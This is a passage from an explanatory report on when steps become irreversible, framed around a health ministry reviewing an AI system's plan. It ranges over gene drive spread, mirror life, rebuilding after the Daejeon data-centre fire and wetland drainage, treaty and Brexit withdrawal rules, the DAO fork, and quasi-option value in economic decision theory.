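The recall formula also describes the spread of a gene drive, with generations in place of days. In a population of constant size, a mosquito that carries one copy of an ordinary gene has, on average, one offspring that carries it. A drive raises this to 1 + e, where e is the drive's efficiency, between 0 and 1. If the modification also weakens carriers so that they have a fraction s fewer offspring, the number of carriers changes by a factor of (1 + e)(1 − s) per generation while they are still rare. This is the earlier formula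 with e for r and s for c. A drive with an efficiency of 0.9 spreads unless it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have by more than 47%. If the reduction is 30%, the number of carriers still grows by a third each generation.

A single surviving copy can restart the spread, but a very small release may die out by chance. If the number of carrier offspring per carrier follows a Poisson distribution (the usual assumption) with an average of 1.33, a single carrier's line dies out about 55% of the time. With ten carriers, all the lines die out in only about one in 400 releases.

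Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) warned in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* that a gene drive field trial intended to stay in one place might not do so. In their mathematical models, based on laboratory data, even the least effective drives then on record usually spread from a small release through the local population, and then into others that exchanged very few migrants with it. Some mosquitoes have or acquire versions of the target gene that the drive can't convert. This resistance, which some biologists had expected to stop gene drives, kept the drive in the models from taking over a large population completely but didn't prevent it from invading.

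The models concern drives that alter a population, whereas a drive that shrinks its population may also leave fewer carriers to take it elsewhere. They also simplify geography and seasons, which can decide whether a few stray mosquitoes survive. These limits make any particular forecast less certain, but they give little reason to expect a trial to stay confined. By the time Connolly and colleagues discussed first field trials in 2024, the debate had largely shifted to whether other designs, including self-limiting ones, would be easier to confine. Noble and colleagues thought self-spreading drives best suited to purposes such as malaria prevention, where people want to reach every wild population. Spread beyond the island is therefore a question for the ministry's neighbours as well.

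Trapping would be a poor way to recall the strain. Traps catch modified and ordinary mosquitoes alike, so the share of carriers stays about the same and can resume rising when the population recovers. Biologists have proposed releasing a second modified strain that blocks the first. *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives* (Vella, Gunning and colleagues, 2017) modelled several versions and found that, with some, the drive and the countermeasure could coexist or rise and fall in turn. In 2021, Taxiarchi, Beaghton and colleagues showed that a blocking strain could prevent a drive from wiping out a population of caged mosquitoes. Nobody has tried this outdoors, because nobody has released a drive there. Even if it worked, the island would still have mosquitoes carrying the countermeasure, and any harm done in the meantime would remain.

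### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, self-replicating organisms that don't yet exist, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* summarises the group's concern that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check, might not act on it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across many ecosystems.

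The fear is that c in the formula would be very low. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, so r might be low as well. The outcome depends on whether natural removal would still exceed r/(1 + r), and nobody has observed a mirror organism that could settle this. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers noted that the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder to infect ordinary cells.

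The group did not think laboratory containment solved the problem, because safeguards can fail through human error or evolution. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, supported a cautious approach but told Chemistry World that he didn't expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. The group estimated that this was at least a decade away. If Zhu is right, researchers who abstain from trying to make one give up almost nothing for now, so his doubt is a weak argument against abstaining.

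The response has mostly been advice. kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences, and that in July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore in September. In October The Straits Times was still calling for global rules, checks on orders of synthetic genetic material, and limits on work aimed at mirror organisms but not on work with useful mirror molecules.

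Mirror life is in a better position than any of the earlier cases because there has been nothing to recall so far. The obvious experiment is to make the organism and see what happens, but that step might be irreversible. Mirror molecules don't reproduce on their own, so researchers can study how immune systems respond to them without making a living mirror cell.

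## When are physical destruction and legal or political commitments final?

The ministry might be unable to restore a drained wetland or cancel a signed contract, even though neither spreads. People can rebuild what they have destroyed only if enough information or living material survives. They can cancel a commitment only if they can afford to and the law and the other parties allow it.

### Rebuilding from a record

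Fire destroyed the roof and spire of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019. Architects had surveyed the medieval roof frame a few years earlier, and an art historian had measured the building with lasers. Carpenters cut new oak beams to the old design, and the cathedral reopened in December 2024. The medieval timber is gone, which matters to historians but not to most visitors.

A copy of data can restore the original exactly, but not necessarily soon. On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 96 computer systems and interrupted 647. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 had backups. But after six days officials had brought back only 110 of the 647, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, and full recovery took 95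 days. One likely reason is that a backup needs a working machine to load it onto, and none of the 96 had a standby system ready to take over, as Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports.

The delay was expensive. The data centre first estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, but state auditors later put it at 351.1 billion, including the cost to society, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The government now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two sites each so that it can restore them within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

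The copy also has to last until somebody notices the damage. Google Drive, for example, lets users restore files modified within the past 25 days, according to Help Net Security's *Google Drive now detects ransomware and helps restore affected files* (2026). If an agent corrupts a spreadsheet that its owner opens once a quarter, the owner may well find out after the 25 days have passed.

### What comes back only in part

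Some damage would be easy to repair if anyone could reach it. In 1991 the main antenna of NASA's Galileo spacecraft jammed while opening on the way to Jupiter. Engineers tried for about two years to free it by remote control, then gave up and used a much slower secondary antenna, with new software to compress the data. NASA estimated that the mission still met about 70% of its scientific goals. The Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror also had a serious fault, but Hubble orbits close enough to Earth for astronauts to reach it, and they fitted corrective optics in 1993.

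Robots on the ground can do similar damage to themselves. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes a joint that burns out when overloaded, leaving the arm with only part of its former range. Moving a robot back to where it was also doesn't undo what it did. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip slips on the cap of a vial. The cap may have moved and its thread may have partly disengaged, and returning the arm changes neither.

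Wetlands are the best-measured case of partial recovery. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) combined 124 studies to compare 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 less disturbed ones. Water levels and flooding returned to normal almost at once. Vertebrates took about five years to reach similar numbers and variety, insects and other small invertebrates five to ten, and plants about thirty.

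Even then, recovery was incomplete. Animal and plant life levelled off at an average of 77% of the reference level, and chemical functions, such as storing carbon and nitrogen in the soil, had reached 74% after 50 to 100 years. The figures for the oldest sites are uncertain because they come from only three wetlands for animals and plants and seven for chemistry. The carbon shortfall is clearer at younger sites, where the soil still held only half the normal amount after twenty years.

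Recovery varied around these averages. Wetlands recovered faster in warm climates, and those larger than 100 hectares recovered faster than small ones. Wetlands connected to rivers or tides had recovered after 20 to 30 years, but those in inland hollows had still not recovered after 50. The ministry would therefore have a fair chance of restoring a large tidal marsh but a poor chance of restoring a small inland swamp.

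Waiting longer may not help a drained fen recover after it is rewetted. *Rewetting does not return drained fen peatlands to their old selves* (Kreyling, Tanneberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 320 rewetted fens, which are peatlands fed partly by groundwater, with 243 near-natural ones in Europe. In 63% of the rewetted fens, the plant life was outside the range typical of near-natural fens. Fens rewetted decades ago were hardly more natural than those rewetted recently, which suggests that a fen either recovers promptly or doesn't recover for at least thirty years.

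This is probably because drainage changes the ground itself. Dry peat decomposes and compacts, so the surface sinks. When people later block the drains, water stands on top of the peat instead of just below it, and tall reeds shade out the mosses that form new peat. Fens that drainage had only slightly disturbed tend to recover better, so the ministry would gradually lose the chance to restore the wetland over the years it stayed dry. Kreyling and colleagues compared fens of different ages and didn't follow the same ones over time, so some of the pattern may reflect changes in restoration methods.

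Peatlands of another type have recovered better. Where people spread live moss on damaged sites, moss cover approached its earlier level within 30 to 35 years, according to *The limits of sustainability of peat as a soilless media for agriculture*. But an ecosystem can look right without working as it did before. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* reports that restoring the shape of a stream's channel does not ensure that the ecosystem functions again.

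### A life, a species, a unique document

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) rates damage to infrastructure, such as a collapsed bridge, as partly reversible, but says that loss of life can make it irreversible. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with relatives within two weeks and resumed testing on public roads that December, but it could not reverse her death.

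Biologists have made limited progress toward reversing an extinction. The last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, died in January 2000. Scientists had frozen some of her cells, and in 2003 used them to produce a clone, which died of a lung defect within minutes of birth. Even a healthy clone would have been female, with no male of her kind to mate with. Frozen cells from many animals would be a better record, but somebody has to collect them while the animals are alive.

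The fire in Daejeon also destroyed documents that nobody can replace. G-Drive, where 125,000 government officials could store their work, was the only system without a backup, and 858 terabytes were lost. The officials in charge had not backed it up because it was large and slow. According to Asia Business Daily, officials had also filed their final reports in another system, so those probably survive. Most of the lost files were drafts and working files. The loss was worst at the Ministry of Personnel Management, where staff reportedly kept everything on G-Drive.

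If an AI system's plan includes deleting or demolishing something, a reviewer can better judge whether the step can be undone by asking what record of the thing exists, whether the step would destroy that record too, and whether anyone has ever rebuilt something similar from that kind of record.

### Leaving a treaty, and deciding to stay after all

For commitments, the law often fixes the recovery window in advance. The main rules for treaties between countries are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. According to the text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1980), a country may leave a treaty in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit provision, a country without that agreement can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least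 twelve months' notice.

The exceptions are narrow and don't cover a government that merely regrets signing. A country may be able to leave if another party has seriously breached the treaty, or if something indispensable to carrying it out has permanently disappeared. It can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. It can't use this argument to escape a treaty that sets a border, or if its own breach caused the change.

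Leaving a treaty releases a country from future obligations but doesn't affect rights that already exist under the treaty. If a treaty turns out to be void, for instance because one side committed fraud, the convention lets a party ask the others to establish, as far as possible, the position that would have existed if nobody had acted on it. Someone whose report an agent has edited by mistake wants the same kind of reversal, but under treaty law a party can ask for it only if the commitment was never valid.

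The convention also lets a country revoke its notice of leaving until the notice takes effect. Hungary reversed its decision to leave the International Criminal Court within such a period in 2026. It had given notice the previous June, and its membership was due to end on 2 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Prime Minister Magyar stops Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC*. Before the year's notice ran out, an election brought a new government to power. On 22 May the government published decisions to stay, which 24.hu's *Megjelent a határozat* (2026) summarises. Parliament approved the reversal the following week by 133 votes to 37, according to *Hungarian Parliament has revoked country’s withdrawal from International Criminal Court*.

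Article 50 of the European Union's founding treaty, which sets the rules for leaving, does not mention revocation. The United Kingdom gave notice under it in March 2017, and a group of British and European politicians later asked a Scottish court whether the country could withdraw the notice without anyone's permission. The Scottish court referred the question to the EU's highest court. The press release *The United Kingdom is free to revoke unilaterally the notification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) sets out the answer, known as the Wightman ruling.

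The United Kingdom could revoke its notice to leave the European Union without the other members' consent. It could do so until a withdrawal agreement came into force or, if there was none, until the two-year notice period and any extension ran out. It had to make the decision democratically, under its own constitution, and inform the other governments in writing, without conditions. It would then have remained a member on the same terms as before.

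The European Commission and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had argued that revocation should require the unanimous approval of the other countries' leaders. They feared that a government might give notice to gain leverage, revoke it shortly before the deadline and then give it again. The judges replied that this rule could force a country out of the EU against its will. They accepted some risk of bluffing to keep the decision reversible, which seems reasonable because it is much harder to rejoin than to revoke notice.

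The United Kingdom left the European Union on 31 January 2020 without using its right to revoke its notice of withdrawal. A day earlier, it could still have stayed by deciding to do so and sending a letter. To rejoin now, it would have to apply as a new member and win the agreement of all 27 member countries, with no guarantee of regaining its former exemptions, such as the one from adopting the euro.

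### Constitutions and long contracts

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. The states approved a national ban on alcohol in 1919, and another amendment repealed it only in 1933. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. Entrenchment lets people rely on a rule, but it also makes a mistaken rule harder to correct.

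Even a rule that nobody may amend depends on officials to uphold it. The constitution of Honduras banned the re-election of presidents and prohibited any amendment to that ban. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the sitting president won a second term two years later.

Contracts are usually compensable, because a party can pay to leave. In 2016 Australia chose a French company to design and build twelve submarines, and in 2021 it cancelled the project before any were built. It agreed to pay the company 555 million euros, and the government put its total spending on the project at 3.4 billion Australian dollars. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce an exit penalty that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interests, but even a fair fee can be more than a small island can afford.

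### The DAO theft

The Ethereum network was designed to make transactions final without any court or contract. Its members' computers each keep a copy of a shared record of payments and small programs, called a blockchain, and reject any entry that breaks the common rules. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on this network. On 17 June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in it and took about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency, roughly a third of the fund. Fortune (2016) explained that no authority could simply return the money, because the design made every executed transaction irreversible, including those that exploited a flaw.

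The network's members still had forty days to recover the stolen ether, because the fund's own rules locked it until 27 July, according to cryptonewz (2016). Friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining money to safety. Developers proposed changing the network's shared rules, and Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make that decision. In an informal vote, holders of 87% of the participating ether supported the change, though voters held only about a twentieth of all ether.

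The change took effect on 20 July. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), it transferred about 12 million ether, both stolen and rescued, to a program from which investors could withdraw their share. About 85% of miners, the operators whose computers added new entries to the record, accepted it. The new rules made a one-off exception to move the money, leaving the theft and every other transaction since 17 June in the record. Restoring the record to its state on 16 June would have cancelled a month of other people's payments.

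The reversal returned the money but also split the community. Some members objected that a record which a majority could override offered no real protection. They kept running the old rules under the name Ethereum Classic, and in their version the theft was never reversed.

The DAO case shows that a "final" record is final only as long as enough people treat it that way. But that case had unusual advantages, since the money could not be moved for forty days and much of the community had invested in the fund. In 2017, a user accidentally froze about 514,000 ether. No thief stood to gain, yet voters holding most of the ether counted in a vote the next year opposed a rescue, and the money stayed frozen. People planning a step therefore should not count on a collective reversal.

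### How a revocable commitment hardens

A right to back out of a commitment can remain unchanged in law while it becomes less and less usable. While the United Kingdom could still revoke its notice to leave the EU, others were already acting on it. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU and employed about 900 people in London, moved to Amsterdam in March 2019, ten months before the country left. Revocation would have preserved British membership but would probably not have brought the agency back. The agency's lease on its London offices ran until 2039 and had no break clause. It argued in court that Brexit had ended the lease, lost, and had to find a tenant to take over the space.

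Politicians sometimes make a commitment hard to reverse on purpose. The US law that created the Social Security pension in 1935 reserves Congress's right to repeal it. But President Franklin Roosevelt had workers contribute to their pensions, and he explained that this would give them a claim no politician could take away. Tens of millions of people now depend on the payments. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed diverting part of the contributions into private accounts. Although his party controlled both houses of Congress, the proposal never came to a vote.

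The ministry's contract could become harder to leave in the same way, even if its exit fee fell every year. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fee is 5 million for each year remaining of the twenty, so it falls from 95 million after one year to 25 million after fifteen. Meanwhile the ministry closes its own mosquito-control teams, the supplier hires islanders, and clinics plan for fewer patients. If reversing these changes would cost another 8 million for each year that has passed, the total cost of leaving rises from 103 million after one year to 145 million after fifteen. A reviewer who read only the contract would see the fee falling and miss the rise in the total cost.

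Hardening is rarely complete. The United Kingdom left the European Union after 47 years, although thousands of companies had organised their business around membership. But nobody has to be notified at any point as a commitment hardens, so a government can lose the practical ability to leave without ever deciding to give it up.

The table below compares the four kinds of step that the ministry has to judge. The recovery windows are typical and can vary from case to case.

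| Kind of step | What makes it final | Usual recovery window | Who can still reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers remember it and keep copies, which no backup can undo | Until the first outsider sees it, often minutes or hours | The few people who hold it, if all are known and cooperate; the owner of a password, by changing it |
| Replication | Copies multiply faster than people can remove them | Days for a computer worm; a few generations for an organism | Whoever can reach nearly every copy or stop the copying |
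| Destruction | No adequate record or living stock survives | As long as someone keeps a backup; years for a wetland, closing gradually; none for a death | Whoever holds the record and can pay for rebuilding; for a death, nobody |
| Commitment | Others acquire rights, then invest and organise around it | Whatever the law or contract sets, often months to two years; after that, exit at a price | The party itself during the window; afterwards usually the other parties, a court or a legislature |

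## How much is it worth to wait before an irreversible step?

Suppose the health ministry has concluded that nobody could recall the modified mosquitoes after a release. It may still want to release them because people are falling ill, and must choose between doing so now and waiting until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when waiting would bring useful information, taking an irreversible step now can be a mistake even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

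### A release that is worth more next year

This example uses invented figures and covers two one-year periods. A release is worth 10 a year if it is harmless and −30 a year if it is harmful, and nobody can stop a harmful release once it has begun. The chance of harm is 20%. Releasing now is therefore worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 over the two years. Doing nothing is worth 0, so a reviewer who compared only these two options would approve the release.

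Suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the strain is harmful. If the ministry waits, it gains nothing in the first year. In the second year it releases the strain only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is therefore worth twice as much as acting now. The ministry gives up an expected gain of 2 in the first year, but avoids an expected loss of 6 from a harmful release in the second.

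The gain from waiting comes from the research. If the ministry waited and learned nothing, it would face the same odds a year later and release the strain for an average gain of 2. The research raises that average to 8. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value, which is the value of what the ministry will learn if it doesn't take the irreversible step now. The net gain from waiting is 8 − 4 = 4, because the ministry gives up the 4 it would gain by acting now. If delay reduced the gain by more than another 4, for instance because the disease reached a second island in the meantime, the ministry should release the strain at once.

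### The model in symbols

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restated the model in a simple form. Let x be 1 if the step is in effect during a period and 0 if it isn't. If x is 1 in the first period, it must be 1 in the second, which is what makes the step irreversible. Let u₁(x) be the expected benefit in the first period and u₂(x, θ) the benefit in the second, where θ is the unknown fact, such as whether the strain is harmful. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The ministry then has four values to compare:

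- Acting now: A = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, θ)]
- Waiting and learning θ: L = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, θ), u₂(1, θ)}]
- Waiting without learning: W = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, θ)], E[u₂(1, θ)]}
- Never acting: N = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, θ)]

In the example, A = 4, L = 8, W = 2 and N = 0. The formulas for L and W differ only in whether the ministry chooses before or after averaging. L applies to a ministry that learns θ, which can choose the better option in each case before the results are averaged. W applies to a ministry that learns nothing, which has to average each option over all cases and then make one choice. The quasi-option value is L − W, which is never negative because a ministry can always ignore what it learns.

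The net gain from waiting, L − A, can be negative, and economists have confused it with quasi-option value. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had calculated the net gain instead. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility is not in itself a reason to reject a step.

### Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value

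Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related measure for business investment. In the symbols above, their option value is max{A, L} − max{A, N}, which is the best that someone can do if they can wait and learn, minus the best they can do if they must choose between now and never. It measures what the opportunity to wait is worth to someone who is still deciding. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains how this differs from the quasi-option value, which measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait.

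The table shows how the two measures change with the chance of harm in the ministry's example.

| Chance of harm | Act now (A) | Wait and learn (L) | Wait, learn nothing (W) | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 9.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 0 | Release now |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Wait |
| 30% | −4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Wait |

At a 5% chance of harm, a ministry that had waited would still benefit from learning whether the strain is harmful, but not by enough to justify waiting. Waiting is better than acting now whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. A ministry that only compared releasing the strain now with never releasing it would approve the release at any chance up to 25%, so between 14% and 25% it would act when it should wait. At 30%, it would reject the plan outright, even though the strain would be worth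 releasing if research showed it to be harmless.

As Traeger points out, the Dixit–Pindyck value gives the simpler rule. If it is positive, waiting is better; if it is zero, acting now is better as long as the expected net benefit is positive. Comparing the quasi-option value directly with the expected net benefit can mislead. At a 15% chance of harm, releasing the strain now is worth 8 and the quasi-option value is only 4.5, yet waiting is worth 8.5. The comparison leaves out W − N, the gain from releasing the strain a year late without having learned anything, which is 4 here. Traeger calls this the simple option value. Releasing now is better only if A − N exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value.

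*Metis AI* (2026) argues that the expected-value optimisation behind most AI systems underweights quasi-option value because it treats a decision as a single calculation. The error comes from leaving "wait, then decide" off the list of options, not from using averages, since L is an expected value too. Fisher and Hanemann likewise wrote that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to add to an analysis that already accounts for future learning. An AI system that included waiting among the plans it compared would need no correction, and a reviewer can check whether it did so.

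A reviewer also needs to know how far apart the possible outcomes are, not just their average. If a harmless release were worth 5 a year and a harmful one −10, the average would still be 2 a year, and acting now and waiting to learn would each be worth 4. With 20 and −70, acting now would still be worth 4, but waiting would be worth 16. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proved a general version of this for companies deciding when to adopt AI. Spreading the possible outcomes further apart around the same average raises the value of waiting or leaves it unchanged, while the value of immediate adoption stays the same.

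### How large the value is in practice

Few people have tried to measure quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann worked out an example, with partly invented figures, for a mountain tract in Mexico where a search had found a wild perennial relative of corn. The expected future benefits were $3.11 billion if the tract was developed and $0.76 billion if it was preserved. The quasi-option value was $0.33 billion, so development was worth starting only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. This requirement could change the decision in a close case but would not stop a very profitable project.

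OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica with a similar result. Uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. A survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, found a much larger effect. The compensation they implicitly wanted for committing at once, instead of learning for another year, exceeded 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and what people say they would pay is weaker evidence than what they do pay. With so few studies, the ministry would do better to estimate its own four values than to borrow a typical figure.

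### Information that is unreliable, late or irrelevant

The example assumed perfect research. Suppose the test detects a harmful strain only with probability q and never flags a harmless one as harmful, and the ministry releases the strain unless the test detects harm. The probability that the ministry releases a harmful strain is then 0.2 × (1 − q), which reduces the value of waiting from 8 to 8 − 6(1 − q), or 2 + 6q. This exceeds 4, the value of acting now, when q is greater than one third, so even a fairly poor test can justify waiting.

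False alarms make waiting less valuable. If the test also flags a harmless strain as harmful with probability f, the ministry loses 8f, and waiting is worth 2 + 6q − 8f. If a test catches 90% of harmful strains but also flags half of the harmless ones, waiting is worth 3.4, so the ministry should release the strain now, even though the detection rate alone would favor waiting.

The information also has to arrive early enough to use. Suppose the effects of a release matter for T years and perfect research takes k years. Releasing now is worth 2T and waiting is worth 8(T − k), so waiting is better only if k is less than three quarters of T. If the strain would be useful for twenty years, the ministry could wait up to fifteen for a conclusive answer. If a vaccine would make the strain unnecessary in two years, it could wait only a year and a half. This calculation weights every year equally,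 and a ministry that cared more about the near future would wait less.

Information that could not change the decision is worth nothing, however early and accurate it is. Suppose "harmful" meant only that the strain brought a benefit of 1 a year instead of 10. The ministry would release it whatever the research showed, so the quasi-option value would be zero, and waiting would reduce the total benefit from 16.4 to 8.2. Before it postpones a step, the ministry should therefore ask which result would change its decision. An agent gains nothing by holding back an email for an hour if nobody will read the draft and no relevant news will arrive in that time.

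### When only a trial would tell

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone took the step. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and think it is often realistic for environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest's plants without felling the forest. In dependent learning, the information comes from taking the step. Their example is offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger if only development can supply the information. How much development is worthwhile depends on how quickly information accumulates as the trial development gets larger.

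Suppose research can't determine whether the strain is harmful, but the ministry can release it in a fraction x of the island and extend the release later. The trial is irreversible. If a trial of any size would show whether the strain is harmful, as Freeman assumed, the plan is worth 8 − 4x. The trial should then be as small as possible. With a trial on a tenth of the island, the plan is worth 7.6, almost as much as perfect research.

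Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the less favourable assumption that the chance of detecting harm equals the fraction x. The first year then brings 2x. The second brings 2 + 6x(1 − x), because learning helps only if harm is detected (probability x), and only in the part of the island where the ministry has not yet released the strain (1 − x). The total is 2 + 8x − 6x². A trial on a tenth of the island is now worth 2.74, less than releasing the strain everywhere at once. The best trial covers two thirds of the island and is worth 4.67.

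Both calculations assume that the gene drive stays within the trial area, but Noble and colleagues' models suggest that it might not. If a release on a tenth of the island covered the rest by the second year, the trial would bring 0.2 in the first year and 2 in the second, whatever the ministry had learned. This total of 2.2 is less than the 4 from an immediate full release, so the trial would combine most of the risk with little of the benefit. Research on caged mosquitoes avoids this problem but may miss harm that appears only in the wild, so it is best treated as an imperfect test with its own q.

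A ministry may be able to learn from both research and a trial. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) define testing value as the extra gain from being able to learn through a trial as well as from information that would arrive anyway. They show that this possibility can make people more cautious, though one might expect the opposite.

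Suppose research has only a one-in-four chance of detecting harm. Without a trial, waiting is worth 3.5 and releasing the strain everywhere at once is worth 4, so the ministry does the latter. If a trial that stays in place on a share x of the island adds 0.75x to the chance of detection, the best plan is to start with five ninths of the island. That plan is worth 4.89, so the testing value is 0.89, and the trial makes the first release smaller. But if research would detect harm half the time and a trial adds 0.5x, the ministry releases the strain on a third of the island when it would otherwise have waited. Trials therefore reduce early damage mainly when the alternative is an immediate full release.

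Reversibility matters even more when the only way to learn is by acting. If the ministry could withdraw a harmful strain after the first year, and a full release would reveal any harm by then, it would gain 2 in the first year and 8 in the second, for a total of 10. That is more than it could get by waiting for perfect research. For this reason, Gans generally favours faster adoption of AI where people can reverse it and can discover harms only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans traces much of the difference to their assumption that society learns about the harms over time even if nobody adopts the technology. People who agree about the risks may therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because they expect the evidence to come from different sources.

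A trial can also be worthwhile for the skills it teaches. In Tewari's model, a company's pilot project builds skills that make later adoption more profitable, and the pilot is better than waiting exactly when those skills are worth more than it costs. The company can abandon the pilot and lose only that cost. The ministry could similarly train its staff by releasing ordinary sterile mosquitoes, which would not put a self-spreading gene into the wild.

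### When the prospect of learning favours a bigger first step

The prospect of learning always strengthens the case for waiting if the choice is all or nothing and the information doesn't depend on taking the step. Henry assumed an all-or-nothing choice. Arrow and Fisher allowed people to develop any fraction of the land, but assumed that the benefits were proportional to the fraction, so the best choice was still to develop all of it or none. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that when people can choose how large a step to take, the prospect of learning can favour a larger irreversible step.

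Let J(x, b) be the best average result of a whole plan whose first step has size x, if people hold beliefs b when they choose the second step. Let J′ be the amount that a slightly larger first step would add. Better information spreads the possible beliefs out. A ministry that will learn the truth will end up believing that the chance of harm is either 0% or 100%, while one that will learn nothing stays at 20%. Epstein's condition has three parts:

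- If J′ is concave in b, so that spreading beliefs out lowers its average, the prospect of better information makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged.
- If J′ is convex in b, the prospect of better information makes the best first step larger or leaves it unchanged.
- If J′ is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the particular information.

Epstein applied this to a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of each, the more farmland it is best to leave for now. Similarly, if trap counts will soon show where the mosquitoes breed, the ministry has a reason to drain fewer hectares of the wetland at first.

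With saving, however, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to spend either less now or more. Someone with a fixed sum decides how much to spend now, knowing that they will learn more about the return on a later investment before making it. Spending is irreversible because it leaves less money for later. The prospect of information is a reason to save more, because it will help the person use the money well. But it also improves their future, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's example, the balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly the value of extra money to a person falls as they get richer. Expected learning increases saving if this measure is below 1, reduces it if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

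The effect may be small. For example, suppose a person with a risk aversion of 2 has an investment that is equally likely to quadruple their money or only return it. If the first year's savings earn no interest and all periods have equal weight, the person saves 64.2% of the sum when no information is coming and 63.9% when they will learn the result before it is time to invest.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a more serious case, the use of a substance that accumulates and may turn out to be toxic. They found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting use earlier only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly they increase saving when their future becomes riskier, is more than twice their risk aversion. For people whose relative risk aversion doesn't change with wealth, this condition again requires relative risk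 aversion below 1, and many estimates are higher.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that learning favours caution whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, which is more often than economists had recognised. But the effect fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A self-spreading release is close to all or nothing, so independent research can only strengthen the ministry's case for waiting. Its decision about how much of a fixed budget to spend on bed nets this year is more like the saver's, and there the prospect of learning might be a reason to spend more now.

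## How can a plan be rearranged so that irreversible steps come later?

The AI system gave the health ministry a numbered list of eight steps, which puts every pair of steps in order even when neither depends on the other. For example, the supplier has to breed the modified strain before anyone can release it, but nobody has to publish the design before draining the wetland. If the ministry identifies which steps depend on others, it can work out how far it can postpone each irreversible step.

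### Necessary and accidental orders

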